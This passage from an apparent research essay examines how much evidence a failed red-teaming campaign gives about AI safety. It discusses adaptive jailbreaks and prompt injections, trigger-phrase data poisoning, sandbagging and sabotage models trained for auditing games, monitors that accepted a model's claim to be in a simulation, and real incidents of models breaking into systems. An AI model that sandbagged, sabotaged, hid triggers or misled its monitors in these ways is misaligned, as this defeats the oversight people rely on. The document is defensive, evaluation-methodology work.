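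Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, they argue, no forecaster who sees only common prompts can succeed. They therefore penalised models during training for the forecast's error, and blocked any change that would have improved the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic user prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of about three. The training repeatedly splits a large collection of prompts into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, so it presumably helps only with rare kinds of prompt that the developer has already collected.

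## Choosing attackers strong enough for a null result to mean something

Jones and colleagues could forecast from a small test because they assumed that attackers do not react to the model's replies. Real attackers do react, so a low failure rate on a sample of prompts may be weak evidence that the model is safe against them, even when the calculations are correct.

A lock with a ten-digit code has ten billion possible codes, so a tester who tries 10,000 at random has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. If none works, the tester can truthfully report a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the share of codes that open the lock. Now suppose the lock clicks whenever a digit is right. A burglar who listens can find each digit in at most ten tries and open the lock within 100. The share of codes that work hasn't changed, but the burglar is certain to find the right one. Language models often give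 attackers similar feedback. An attacker who gets a hesitant refusal instead of a flat one learns that the last change helped, keeps it and tries another.

Testers who work through a list of known jailbreaks are running a fixed attack. In an adaptive attack, testers design their attempts for the particular defence and adjust them to how it responds. The choice between the two largely determines the detection rate, and therefore how much evidence a null result provides.

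### The same system under weak and strong attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model will read, such as an email.) Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter the model's inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. For most of them, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero.

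The researchers had three kinds of automated attacker and more than 500 people who entered an online contest. For each defence, they chose whichever attacker seemed most likely to succeed. They confirmed the successes by hand to check that the attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring. All twelve defences failed, most of them against attacks that worked more than 90% of the time.

These results allow a rough estimate of how well the original tests detected breakable defences. If "most" means at least seven of the twelve, the tests missed at least seven breakable systems out of twelve, a detection rate of at most 42%. A pass would then have multiplied the odds that a defence was sound by at most 1.7. This estimate probably underrates the tests, because researchers seldom publish a defence that fails its own tests, so the sample leaves out the bad defences that such tests caught.

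The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already seen a similar jump with an older model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. CAISI first used existing prompt injections to try to hijack agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A joint team with the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on others it had held back. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the team had not used to develop them.

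Newer models resist much better, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. One arm applied six fixed disguises to every request, for 46,956 attempts per model. In another, a smaller language model used the target's replies to search for a wording that worked, without help from a human expert.

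| System | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add instructions | Fixed attacks: as low as 1% | Adaptive search: over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| A model trained on known attacks | Fixed attacks: 2% | Adaptive search: 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| A defence with a hidden check | Search without knowledge of the defence: 76% | Search with full knowledge: 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
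| Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent | Best existing attack: 11% | Best attack built for the model: 81% | CAISI |
| The same agent, five malicious tasks | One try: 57% | 25 tries: 80% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | Fixed disguises: 0.17% | Adaptive search: 8.5% | Franco |
| Fable 5 | Fixed disguises: 0.04% | Adaptive search: 5.0% | Franco |

The first version of Franco's paper, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), reported higher figures for adaptive search, 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. It counted an answer as harmful if two of three judge models labeled it harmful, and one of those judges had confirmed nearly every accusation of harm. The revision uses five judges from different companies and requires four of them to label an answer harmful.

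At a success rate of 0.04%, a developer who tested Fable 5 with 520 of the disguised requests would have had about an 81% chance of seeing no failures. The adaptive search would have produced about 26 failures from the same number of requests.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and broke every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. This is one reason that fixed attacks fail. Lists of known jailbreaks mostly contain attacks that worked on earlier models, so a robust new model will probably resist them even if it has other weaknesses.

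An attack that rarely works on one model can work much more often on the next. Franco also tried a one-shot attack, which rewrites a request once without feedback. It succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% against the later Fable 5.1, where adaptive search did only slightly better, at 8.8%. A developer who had dropped the one-shot attack because it hardly worked on Fable 5 would have missed the increase.

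### Seven choices that set an attacker's strength

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide how strong the attackers will be. The main choices are the attackers' expertise, access to the model's internals or training data, knowledge of the defence, feedback during the exercise, available computing power, help from AI, and rewards for success.

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the automated search on a subset of their defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This slightly overstates the humans' advantage, since only one of several hundred people had to succeed. Subject knowledge matters as well as skill with prompts, because a tester who knows no chemistry may obtain a dangerous answer and fail to recognise it. A null result from novices therefore supports a claim only about novices, and only until an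 expert publishes a method they can copy.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, attackers can study or retrain it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safeguards of 22 such models by retraining them. A null result from people who could only type prompts is therefore very weak evidence that such a model is safe. If the weights are secret, outsiders can only type prompts too, and the null result applies as long as nobody steals the weights. Access to weights does not guarantee a strong attack. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks that use a language model's internal calculations are still unreliable, and they generally recommend attacks that work on the text.

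Access to training data matters because someone may have tampered with the data to teach the model to misbehave when given a secret phrase. A nearly correct guess may get the same response as any other wrong guess, leaving the red team with no sign that it is close. A red team that cannot inspect the data therefore has almost no chance of guessing the phrase, and its null result is almost no evidence that the model is free of such tampering. Work by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested in October 2025 that this tampering may be easier than people had believed.

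Since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883, cryptographers have assumed that the attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. Attackers did well against the defence with the hidden check before they knew its design, but they did better once they knew it. If attackers fail without knowing how a defence works, they may have failed because of the secrecy, and the null result could become worthless once somebody describes the defence in public.

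Nearly every real attacker can see the model's replies, so a null result from testers who couldn't learn from those replies is weak evidence of safety. Testers can also be given more feedback than any outsider gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers unprotected versions of its models, documents about its safeguards, and live scores from the filters that look for jailbreaks. Anthropic found that deeper access led the testers to more sophisticated weaknesses. If testers with this much access still fail, outsiders will probably fail too, but if they succeed, the developer doesn't yet know whether an outsider could have done the same.

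A null result from one try at each request does not rule out success on a second try, as CAISI's repeated tries show. But a larger computing budget does not help every attacker equally. Against both Fable models, about half of the successes that Franco's adaptive search found came at the first of its three steps, and few came at the last. When further steps add few successes, using the compute for a different kind of attacker may be better. A null result from a small budget is still useful to a developer who claims only that its model resists attackers with small budgets.

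Panfilov and colleagues used their retrained AI models to attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Against a given target, success fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker. If a developer attacks a new model with last year's model, few attacks will succeed whether or not the new model is sound, so the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. However, four early Llama models resisted better than their scores predicted, and CAISI found no uniform link between capability and robustness in its contest data.

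An AI attacker may also not try hard enough. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes asking Claude to attack weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. At first Claude wrote that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After some encouragement and several more days of work, it found an attack on one version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The earlier null result was mainly evidence about Claude's expectations. Anyone using an AI red team should therefore read its working to check that it made serious attempts.

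Attackers also need a reason to try, so a null result from people competing for $1,000 is weak evidence about a criminal who could earn a million from a break. Gray Swan, which runs public attack contests, paid cash prizes in one it held with the UK AI Security Institute, and contestants broke every model many times. But prizes also attract more people and more attempts, so the contest's results do not show how much the money itself contributes.

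### When two attack success rates can be compared

A developer who claims that a new model resists attack better than its predecessor, or that this year's red team is stronger than last year's, is usually comparing attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that such a comparison is meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a good estimate of its own quantity (measurement validity).

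Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one, against the same model. The new method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work. The established method was scored on one answer per request. An attack that works on just 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 with probability

1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%,

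so the two figures do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, to a small Llama 2 model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that made the answers more random, and 83% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. The same problem affects null results. Zero successes with one try per request is much weaker evidence than zero with 392.

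An attack success rate can be invalid because the requests don't clearly break the rules they are meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in one published set that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. A model that answers requests like these gets a high attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

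Validity can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. With one try per request, the measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first system, the measured rate of harmful answers will be 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% from the second, the measured rate will be 60%. The first system looks safer, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. The main danger for a null result is a judge that misses most harmful answers, because it can make an unsafe system appear to have no failures. When Franco's five judges were shown the same suspected failures,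 the share they confirmed ranged from 20% to 66.5%.

Franco used the same requests and the same five judges for all three models, but Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the other two, so its higher rates may partly reflect a stronger attacker. The ranking also depends on how many judges it takes to count a failure. When results from adaptive search and the one-shot attack are pooled, Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 does worst if three or more must agree.

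Refusals complicate the comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5. In the same pooled results, Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that did get an answer, adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore gives attackers harmful answers less often because it refuses more, but the two models are about equally vulnerable to this attack when they do answer.

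Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves only as an existence proof, since that needs one confirmed failure and no success rate.

### How a null result expires

Cryptographers rely on null results more openly than most engineers do. They trust many schemes largely because skilled people have tried to break them and failed. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. On 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST advanced it to a third round, according to *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

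On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and efficiency had been its main attraction. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July.

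The null result for HAWK was weaker than "two years of expert review" suggests. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen notes that NIST had asked in its May report for more analysis of the mathematical problem behind HAWK. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that the team had knowingly taken a risk for efficiency. A reviewer who asked only whether anyone had broken HAWK would have overlooked those earlier attacks.

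The attackers had also improved. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and AI had made such thoroughness much easier to achieve. Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, so HAWK might not have lasted much longer without AI.

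Saarinen describes another null result that did not last. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash prizes for solving graded puzzles based on the McEliece encryption scheme. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest puzzle anyone had solved was rated 83. In 2026 Saarinen used a method that came out of experiments with AI to solve five harder ones, including one rated 252 that took about six minutes on a laptop. The ratings measure only resistance to crude guessing, and the method works only for certain settings of the scheme, but the unclaimed prizes were still poor evidence that those puzzles would stay hard.

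The failure of attackers in 2024 supports a claim about 2026 only if attackers have not become stronger since then, and those targeting language models almost certainly have. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that each more capable open model increases the risk to systems already in use. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger automated method for jailbreaking the best-defended systems. Developers whose null results are older than that method need to test again before relying on those results.

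### How far the case for trusting ciphers carries over

A cryptographer could reply that long public scrutiny is still the best reason to trust a cipher, and that HAWK's fate supports this. Standards bodies hold open reviews to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme, and HAWK's review did so. AES has been a standard since 2001 and has survived every attack by public researchers and, in private, by the US National Security Agency. It also kept nearly all of its safety margin against Claude, a much stronger attacker. Claude's attack covers only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in the version it targeted, and it requires the attacker to obtain 2^105 encryptions of chosen messages, which nobody could do.

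The amount and quality of scrutiny matter more than the number of years it has lasted. *Cryptography Engineering* argues that even for old public-key methods such as RSA, too few people have analysed the underlying problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. But scrutiny of ciphers benefits from several conditions that AI models mostly lack.

A cipher stays the same while people attack it, so failed attacks build up a record of its strength. Developers replace AI models within months, and Franco's results for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggest that one version's good record does not reliably hold for the next. A cipher's design is also public, whereas most leading AI developers keep their models' weights private and show the details of their safeguards to only a few testers.

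Cryptographers can also measure a cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The closest equivalent for AI is to attack the same model with some of its safeguards removed, as Anthropic let government testers do, but nobody can yet use the result to measure how close the fully safeguarded model is to failing. A broken cipher is also easier to recognise than a failed model. If the attack is practical enough to run, anyone can check that it recovers the key, whereas Franco's judges often disagreed about whether a model had failed.

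The biggest difference is that attacks on the full AES cipher have long failed, while attacks on leading AI models have repeatedly succeeded. In the contest that CAISI analysed, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. For now, public scrutiny of general-purpose models mostly finds failures, so a developer cannot cite it as a null result.

Part of a system might do better. A developer could publish the design of a filter for one narrow subject, leave it unchanged for several years and offer a standing prize to anyone who gets past it. If skilled attackers kept failing, people could begin to trust the filter as they would a young cipher. But as with a young cipher, there would be a risk that the next generation of attackers could defeat it in only 60 hours.

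## Testing the red team on models with known faults

A red team can have experts, deep access, computing power and cash prizes and still miss most faults. A developer has to measure the team's detection rate with a positive control, by giving the team a system known to have the fault and seeing whether they find it. Medical laboratories do the same when they test a sample known to contain a virus alongside the patients' samples. If the test misses the virus in that sample, the laboratory discards the day's negative results.

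Software engineers have a version of this called error seeding, whose statistics Harlan Mills of IBM worked out in the early 1970s. An engineer plants bugs in a program and gives it to testers who don't know where they are. Suppose the testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs, along with 30 bugs that nobody planted. If they found three-quarters of the natural bugs too, the program started with about 40 and ten remain. This method fails when the testers find no natural bugs, because the estimate is then zero whether they caught 19 of the planted bugs or only one, so a null result needs a calculation that takes the detection rate into account.

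### The weight of a null campaign

The likelihood ratio supplies that calculation. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the earlier formula for a null result becomes

[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]^n,

where q1 is the detection rate and q0 the background rate. Campaigns are independent only if each starts afresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the last. Kaur expresses the result in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, and compares procedures that all break 90% of unacceptable systems:

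| Detection rate (q1) | Background rate (q0) | Null campaigns | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any number | 1 | 0 |

One null campaign by the first procedure is stronger evidence than five by the second, even though both would have the same attack success rate on unacceptable systems. In the last row, the attack breaks nine models in ten whether or not they are acceptable, so its failure to break a model is not evidence that the model is acceptable.

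Measuring q0 requires including acceptable models without telling the auditors which ones they are. If auditors know that every model they receive has a planted fault, they will keep looking until they find something, and nobody will learn how often they raise false alarms. Kaur considers q0 harder to estimate than q1 and recommends using an upper bound for it, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence's strength.

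If the detection rate q1 is high, a modest error in q0 has little effect on the strength of a null result as evidence. With q1 at 0.8, raising q0 from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the likelihood ratio from 4.75 to 4. Lowering q1 from 0.8 to 0.6, with q0 at 0.05, halves the ratio from 4.75 to about 2.4.

### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose a red team catches eight of ten planted faults, and its background rate is 0.05. Its estimated detection rate is 0.8, so one campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that a system is acceptable by 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. With only ten faults, however, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 0.44 to 0.97. At the low end, the multiplier is only 0.95 / 0.56, or about 1.7. A reviewer who started at even odds would end up 83% confident that the system is acceptable if the detection rate is 0.8, but only 63% confident if it is 0.44.

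More controls narrow this range. If the team caught 80 of 100 planted faults, the low end of the interval would be 0.71 and the cautious ratio would be about 3.3. Even a team that catches all m planted faults could have a miss rate as high as about 3.7/m. This follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, with 3.7 in place of 3 because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. To claim a ratio of 10 from one null campaign at the cautious end, with q0 at 0.05, the developer would need a team that had caught every one of about 37 planted faults.

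Repeating the campaign makes uncertainty about the detection rate matter more. Five campaigns that found nothing would multiply the odds that the model lacks the fault by about 2,400 if the detection rate were 0.8, but only by about 15 if it were 0.44.

The formula also assumes that each campaign has the usual chance of catching a fault the previous one missed, which is false if the team consistently misses some kinds of fault. If a team always finds half of all kinds of fault but none of the rest, its average detection rate is 0.5. With q0 at 0.05, the formula then gives a ratio of 25 for five null campaigns. The true ratio is about 1.5, because the later campaigns miss the same faults as the first. Developers should therefore report detection rates for each kind of fault and use different methods in successive campaigns.

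### Auditing games

Most of the published experiments concern hidden behaviours rather than jailbreaks. Researchers train an unwanted behaviour into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. This is called an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using these games to test auditors. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective.

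Three of four teams found the one planted objective, which shows how much teams differ but not how a team would do on other faults. The participants also can't repeat the game, because they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which can start the same game from scratch any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents' most useful tools were a search of the model's training data and methods for inspecting its internal activity, neither of which is available to an auditor with only a chat window.

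*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute that included acceptable models as well as faulty ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The builders trained a model called Cedar to imitate a much smaller model unless its prompt contained a password. They trained another, Oak, to underperform only on hacking exercises, and its password was a small change in the formatting of its tool descriptions. The other three models were benign, but the builders tried to make them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it appear larger.

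The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and checking the models' internal activity for signs of deception. They correctly flagged Oak, but they also flagged all three benign models. They were willing to see only Cedar deployed, which was also faulty. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak.

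In the second round, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged two of three benign models. If these rates were accurate estimates of q1 and q0, a null result would have been 0.33 / 0.50, or about 0.67, times as likely for a benign model as for a sandbagger, so it would have counted against the model. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. But the game shows that a developer can't assume a low background rate. The auditors' best method was to train a model on one correct answer, which always restored a sandbagger's hidden ability. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

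In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An auditing agent tested all five. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly.

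The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had noted sabotage by the other two when reading individual transcripts, but left this out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. A developer who measured the detection rate with a human reviewer and then ran audits without one would therefore overstate the evidence from a null result. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the result supports a claim only about open sabotage.

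| Exercise | Faulty models or behaviours caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first round | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent, 2025 | 7 of 10 | None in the count |

A red team that finds the known fault in three out of three tests could still have a low detection rate, because the 95% interval for that rate starts at 29%. For seven out of ten, the interval starts at 35%.

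### Detection rates by tool and by fault

Larger sets of faulty models give more precise figures. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

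An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
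| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse at finding faults. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Adding tools therefore doesn't necessarily raise a red team's detection rate, and the developer has to measure that rate for the whole procedure rather than for each tool.

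The agent's success depended as much on the kind of fault as on the tool. With chat alone, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. With Petri's reports, it found the animal welfare fault in 37 runs and the deference in 41. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone, and 15 times with each of two helper models. An overall average would hide which faults each tool tends to miss, and running the chat-only agent many more times would be a poor way to find the ones it misses.

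*Introspection Adapters* (2026) later reported a 59% success rate on AuditBench with an add-on trained to make a model describe the behaviours it has learned. The paper listed the next-best method at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own method, so the improvement may be small.

A developer can't put these success rates straight into the formula as q1. The agent always makes ten guesses, so it never returns a null result. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so there is no background rate. The runs also cover only 14 behaviours. Sixteen attempts at the same model provide little evidence about how the agent would do on a fifteenth behaviour, for the same reason that near-identical prompts provide less evidence than independent ones.

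### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Mills's method assumed that planted bugs were as easy to find as natural ones, and positive controls for AI rely on the same assumption. If planted faults are easier to find, the measured detection rate is too high, and a null result seems to be stronger evidence than it is. Planted faults that are harder to find have the opposite effect.

Testing on planted faults could make q1 too high or too low. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from ordinary training. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of their saboteur models' confessions were a by-product of the training. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do it without written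 reasoning that an auditor might have read. A model that developed sandbagging by accident might need such reasoning, which would make it easier to catch, or it might be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods. q1 would also be too high if the model being assessed behaves differently when it recognises a test and the control model can't do this.

AuditBench shows how large the error could be. Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. If these were true detection rates and q0 were 0.05, a null result would have a ratio of about 2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in "model organisms" (models with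 planted faults) that had racial and gender biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor who could only question it found the bias (correlation 0.79).

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on models made in many ways, because nobody knows which way produces faults most like those a future model would develop naturally. A cautious developer could then use the detection rate for the group whose faults were hardest to find, instead of the average across groups.

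The controls also need testing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against a standard set in advance. Each model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little, so including them would make the detection rate look too low. But excluding them keeps the most conspicuous faults and removes the faint ones that auditors would find hardest.

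A more direct answer is to produce the fault through something close to normal training. Anthropic describes such an exercise in its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers trained four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 using realistic variants of the company's training process. The automated audit rated all four worse than comparable baseline models, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. The reviewers also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baselines, so the exercise was a better test of detection than of false alarms.

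Anthropic took this result, together with the seven out of ten and the three out of three, as evidence that its methods catch "at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied". That fairly describes 14 out of 17, but the claim covers only the behaviours studied. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that the controls were weaker models than Opus 4.6, and that only the 2025 game with human teams involved an extensive effort to make the fault hard to find.

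METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity, or detection rate, of Anthropic's audit. METR knew of mild misbehaviour that the audit had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It recommended red-teaming several of Anthropic's review processes, including the monitoring of its coding agents.

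Later events supported METR's doubts. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. This is consistent with the result of Treutlein and colleagues, because their planted saboteurs were trying to harm Anthropic, whereas the models in the incidents were recklessly pursuing their assigned task. But it shows that a good detection rate for one kind of fault is weak evidence that auditing will detect another.

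Incidents like these give developers naturally occurring faults to use as controls. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read a model's reasoning caught two but missed the most serious, because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted the claim. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found all four known incidents but nothing else as severe. The known incidents served as a positive control for this null result, though finding four out of four is still consistent with a detection rate as low as 40%.

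The people who designed that search already knew about the four incidents, so its success shows mainly that it can find similar failures. A fairer control would give a model with a natural fault to auditors who had never heard of it. Such human auditors are hard to find once an incident is public, but a developer could use an AI auditor whose training data ended before the incident and block its access to the news.

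## Turning hours, money and time to failure into evidence

If a red team breaks every system it attacks, its successes alone can't show which systems are stronger. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But finding one took ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another.

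Time to failure is the number of hours, attempts or dollars that attackers use before their first success of a given kind. It is direct evidence about the claim that breaking a system takes more than a stated amount of time, effort or money.

A search that ends without success gives only a lower limit on the time needed to break the system, because the attackers might have succeeded an hour later, or never. Statisticians call such a result censored, as when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Suppose one team breaks a system after 10 hours, a second breaks it after 20, and a third gives up after 90. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the average time to success is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 120 / 2 = 60 hours. Averaging only the two successes gives 15 hours, which ignores the third team. Averaging all three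 times gives 40 hours, which treats the third team as if it had succeeded when it stopped.

### A constant rate of discovery

When nobody has succeeded, there is nothing to divide by, and the developer needs a bound instead. The simplest model assumes that every hour of attack has the same small chance, λ, of producing a universal jailbreak, whoever is attacking and whatever they have already tried. The probability that t hours produce none is then

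e^(−λt).

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, which is the rule of three with hours in place of prompts. If attackers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on their discovery rate is one per 1,000 hours. The developer can therefore claim an average time to failure of at least 1,000 hours, a third of the time the attackers spent.

Kaur's comparison of two rates also works for hours. Suppose one discovery per 1,000 hours is unacceptable and one per 10,000 is acceptable. Then 3,000 hours without a discovery give a likelihood ratio of e^(3 − 0.3), or about 15, in favour of the acceptable rate. If the developer wants to claim a rate ten times lower, so that one discovery per 10,000 hours is unacceptable and one per 100,000 is acceptable, the same 3,000 hours give a ratio of only 1.3.

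Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software turns clean hours into a forecast. Take an observer with a flat prior, who starts out thinking every value of λ equally plausible. After t clean hours, this observer's belief about λ has the density t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over that density gives

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s).

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another 3,000 is one half, and the chance of lasting another 27,000 is one tenth. For a popular chatbot, 27,000 hours is not much, since 2,700 hobbyists would reach that total in a weekend if each spent ten hours on it.

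The number of attackers matters for the same reason. Against a system with an average time to failure of 1,000 hours, one person who tries for ten hours has a 1% chance of success. If 100 people each try for ten hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A developer should therefore compare the time to failure with the total time that all attackers are likely to spend.

### Why hours are not interchangeable

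The model gives every hour equal weight, regardless of the tester's skill. Suppose that novices with no chance of success put in 2,900 of the 3,000 hours and experts put in the other 100. The null result then puts an upper limit of one per 33 hours on the experts' discovery rate, which is 30 times the pooled limit. The pooled limit would still be right for a future crowd with the same mix of skill, but developers are usually more worried about the experts.

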